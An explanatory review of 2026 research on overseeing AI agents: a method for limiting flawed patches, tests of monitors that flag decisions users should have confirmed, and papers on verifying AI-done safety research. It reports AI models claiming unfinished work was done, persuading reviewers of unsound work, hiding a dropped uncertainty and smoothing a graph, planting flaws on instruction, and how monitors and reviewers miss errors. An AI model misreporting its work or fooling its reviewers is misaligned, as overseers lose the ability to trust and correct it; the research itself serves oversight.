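Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough patch for each. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy also saw four random files from the project.

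| Choice of patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick one | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Picking the thorough patch at random for one task in 11, and the quick one otherwise, would also have accepted about 5% flawed patches and solved about 13.5% of the tasks. The method solved 14.3%, or two or three more tasks out of 300. Its main advantage over random choice is that it doesn't require knowing in advance how often the patches are flawed. When that rate jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a test, the share of accepted flaws stayed within about two points of the target.

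The method reduced performance less in text games where a model can gain points by lying or stealing. With a target of 15%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable violations in 12.7% of its moves, compared with 21.5% without the method, and scored about as many points.

In the programming experiment, the program learned immediately whether the chosen patch was flawed, because the researchers had planted the flaws. A real project might find out months later. For outcomes that arrive up to *D* decisions late, Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* decisions:

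*average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1] / n*

*λ₀* is the starting caution, and *λ̄* is the level above which the agent always chooses the fallback. In the proof, the total change in *λ* tracks how far total losses have exceeded the target. Without delay, *λ* can't rise much above *λ̄*, because above that level the agent takes only the harmless fallback. This limits the total excess. Delay raises the limit, because up to *D* more losses can build up before the program receives feedback on them. Dividing the limit by *n* gives a limit on the average excess, which shrinks as decisions accumulate.

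If *D* is 1,000, delay adds 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 to the limit after 10,000 decisions. With a target of 0.05, the guarantee allows an average loss of about 0.15, even if the other terms are negligible. The shop agent makes 200 decisions a day and waits 30 days for outcomes, so its *D* is 6,000. Delay adds 0.6 to its limit after 10,000 decisions. This addition falls to 0.01 after 600,000 decisions, which take the agent more than eight years.

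A cautious start improves this worst case. If *λ₀* is *λ̄ + η(D + 1)*, the extra term disappears and the average loss never exceeds the target. But with a target of 0.05, the shop agent would then take only the fallback for about 630 days while its caution came down. The shop also has no obvious harmless fallback, because an agent that orders nothing leaves the shelves empty.

The losses also have to be measured without bias. Random errors in the reported losses average out over time, but errors in one direction can keep the true loss above the target forever. If a restaurant responds to short deliveries by ordering less without complaining, and the shop records no loss, the program will treat the short deliveries as harmless and make the agent less cautious.

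Keeping average loss within a limit doesn't rule out a disaster. A target of 0.05 allows 500 fully harmful actions in 10,000, and one of those could delete the shop's only accounts. That deletion would add at most 0.0001 to the average, and the program would become more cautious only afterward. Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

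### Checking monitors against users' later corrections

A manager can only approve decisions they know about. Agents make many choices without mentioning them, and the record of a long job can be too long to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether another model can pick out the choices the user should have known about.

One study used users' later objections to identify the agent decisions that had most needed their confirmation. It selected 100 real programming sessions in which the user eventually pushed back on something the agent had done, such as by correcting it or reporting that it had failed. For example, an agent cleaning up after a session might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. Annotators described each decision and the evidence for it that was available before the user objected. A monitor then saw only the earlier part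 of the session and had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation.

Sun and colleagues also developed an ordinary program to organise the record for the monitor. It groups the entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported, and links them to the original text. The program doesn't learn from the users' corrections, which serve only to test the monitors.

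When the monitors read the organised record instead of the original, their agreement with the annotators' descriptions, averaged over eight models, rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of sessions in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 51% to 56%. Longer sessions were harder to monitor, and with the original record, three of the monitors found correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third.

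In that test, the monitors knew that every session contained such a decision. A separate test mixed 50 sessions that contained such a decision with 50 that didn't.

| Monitor | Caught, original record | False alarms, original record | Caught, organised record | False alarms, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

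GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm almost every time, so its alarms carried little information. GLM-5.3 did best, but even its alarms would often be wrong where such decisions are rare. If one session in 20 contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 18 alarms in 100 sessions, and only about three would be justified. A manager who gets that many false alarms may soon stop reading them.

Each of these three monitors failed to identify the decision properly in 55–59 of the 100 sessions, even though it had the evidence every time. Giving a monitor more of the record therefore probably won't help much unless it also gets better at recognising which choices matter to a user.

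Sun and colleagues also built the organised record into a review step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one task, Codex compared several versions of a classifier and recommended one that got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original. The review revealed that 8 of the 80 extra samples used to train the recommended version were altered copies of test cases. Codex then kept the original and told the user why. The review revealed a hidden problem in all five tasks they tried, though they ran each task only once with the review and once without it.

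Users' corrections are useful because they often arrive long before the final outcome, but users can correct only what they notice. If nobody notices that the shop agent left empty shelves out of its sales figures, nobody will correct the omission. A shop that judged its monitors only against users' corrections would end up with monitors that are good at finding mistakes users would have noticed without them.

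### Hard to check, or only hard to check now?

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI systems behave worst on tasks that are hard to check. In his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left difficult parts of large projects undone, said they had finished, and mentioned the gaps vaguely if at all. He suspects that poor grading during training is the main cause. A moderator's summary in the LessWrong discussion of the piece explains that if a grader can't tell successful work from work that only looks successful, training rewards both equally, and looking successful usually takes less effort.

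Greenblatt found it helpful to have a separate copy of the model review the work, but the first copy's write-up occasionally convinced the reviewer that the work was sound, even when he had told the reviewer to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. With reviews and prompts tailored to two specific problems, he solved about 80% of one and 50% of the other.

His evidence is mostly personal experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. He also gave them unusually hard jobs with little supervision, which he says makes these problems more common. In April 2026, he thought it about 70% likely that these problems would be much rarer within a year on jobs like his. But he expected them to persist on work that experts disagree about, that programs can't test, and that is hardly easier to check than to do.

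An employee of an AI company replied that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and Greenblatt agreed. That supports the view that models often know about errors they don't mention. But asking doesn't always work. Another reader quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used Claude to write a research paper. When Schwartz asked Claude to check again for mistakes, it found none, even though it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a graph and smoothed the curve to make it look better.

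Another reply was that much of this work becomes easier to check with time. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it is written, but after six months some of its predictions have come true or failed. Developers could collect these results by having the AI suggest a date to review what worked. This is plausible for forecasts, since Turtel and colleagues improved a model by training it on events whose outcomes were already known.

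Advice is harder to judge, even once the outcome is known, because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. If the shop follows the agent's advice to stop selling to restaurants and serve only walk-in customers, the manager can later check only the predictions the agent wrote down, such as how many new shoppers would come each week.

The same reader made an exception for work that may never get a clear outcome, such as deciding whether a plan for alignment research is good or whether a claim about a model's inner workings makes conceptual sense. Experts can still disagree about such questions after two years. Greenblatt worries most about this kind of work because he expects people to hand most AI safety research over to AI systems at some point. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that research on making AI more capable is fairly easy to verify, since an agent can try many things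 and watch its scores improve. If so, AI could speed up capabilities research, which creates risks, more than the safety research meant to reduce them.

### When reviewers miss the agent's errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), examines what could go wrong when agents do this safety research. It considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to work out whether the next one is safe to release. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new agent isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The paper concludes that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research don't sabotage it.

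They give five reasons why reviewers would miss more of the agents' errors than of human researchers' errors:

- **Training for approval.** Training that rewards work people approve of removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
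- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** Research on systems far more capable than people may rely on concepts that reviewers can't follow.
- **Shared errors.** Agents with the same weights, training data and training process may all make the same mistake.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry. When an assessment draws on many studies, it is also harder to notice which of them depend on each other.

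Training an agent for reviewers' approval doesn't necessarily increase the number of errors they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They miss 19. If training removes 99 of the obvious errors, reviewers miss about nine, even though the share of errors they catch falls from 83% to 17%. The work has improved, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that the work is correct. The number of missed errors grows only if training also produces new subtle ones, which can happen because persuasive mistakes earn approval too.

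Shared errors can make a large amount of evidence worth little more than a single study. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. A reviewer who checks each paper separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers also share biases, so adding reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem.

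An agent and its overseer can share errors, as the shop agent and its chief executive may have done in Anthropic's office shop. Using a different model for oversight should help, but not if both models have learned the same wrong idea of what counts as success. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) raise this problem in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. A single pass or fail at the end gives little information about a long task, so researchers increasingly score the steps. If the step scores used in training and testing rest on the same false assumption, the test can't reveal the error. For example, if the shop agent's training and its monthly review both count low waste as progress, an agent that orders too little will do well in both.

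Other sciences usually correct such mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this process, because the observation that exposes an overoptimistic assessment might be a catastrophe.

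Clymer (2025) is more hopeful. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, he says he thinks people can train agents to reason well without knowing the answers themselves. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and reward the agent for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties. They would guide the agent's reasoning but leave it to reach the answers itself.

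Developers would then have to test whether the good reasoning carries over to harder questions. Clymer suggests training agents without data from after 2020 and checking whether they can discover important results that researchers found later. He accepts that the plan fails if an agent only appears to seek the truth. One reader objected that an agent might also distinguish original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and take care only with the work they can evaluate.

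Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on finished research that the agents haven't seen. Evaluators can then use delayed outcomes even in safety research, because those outcomes are already known. But the tests cover only questions that later work settled, and an agent that does well on those could still be wrong about questions that experts still dispute.
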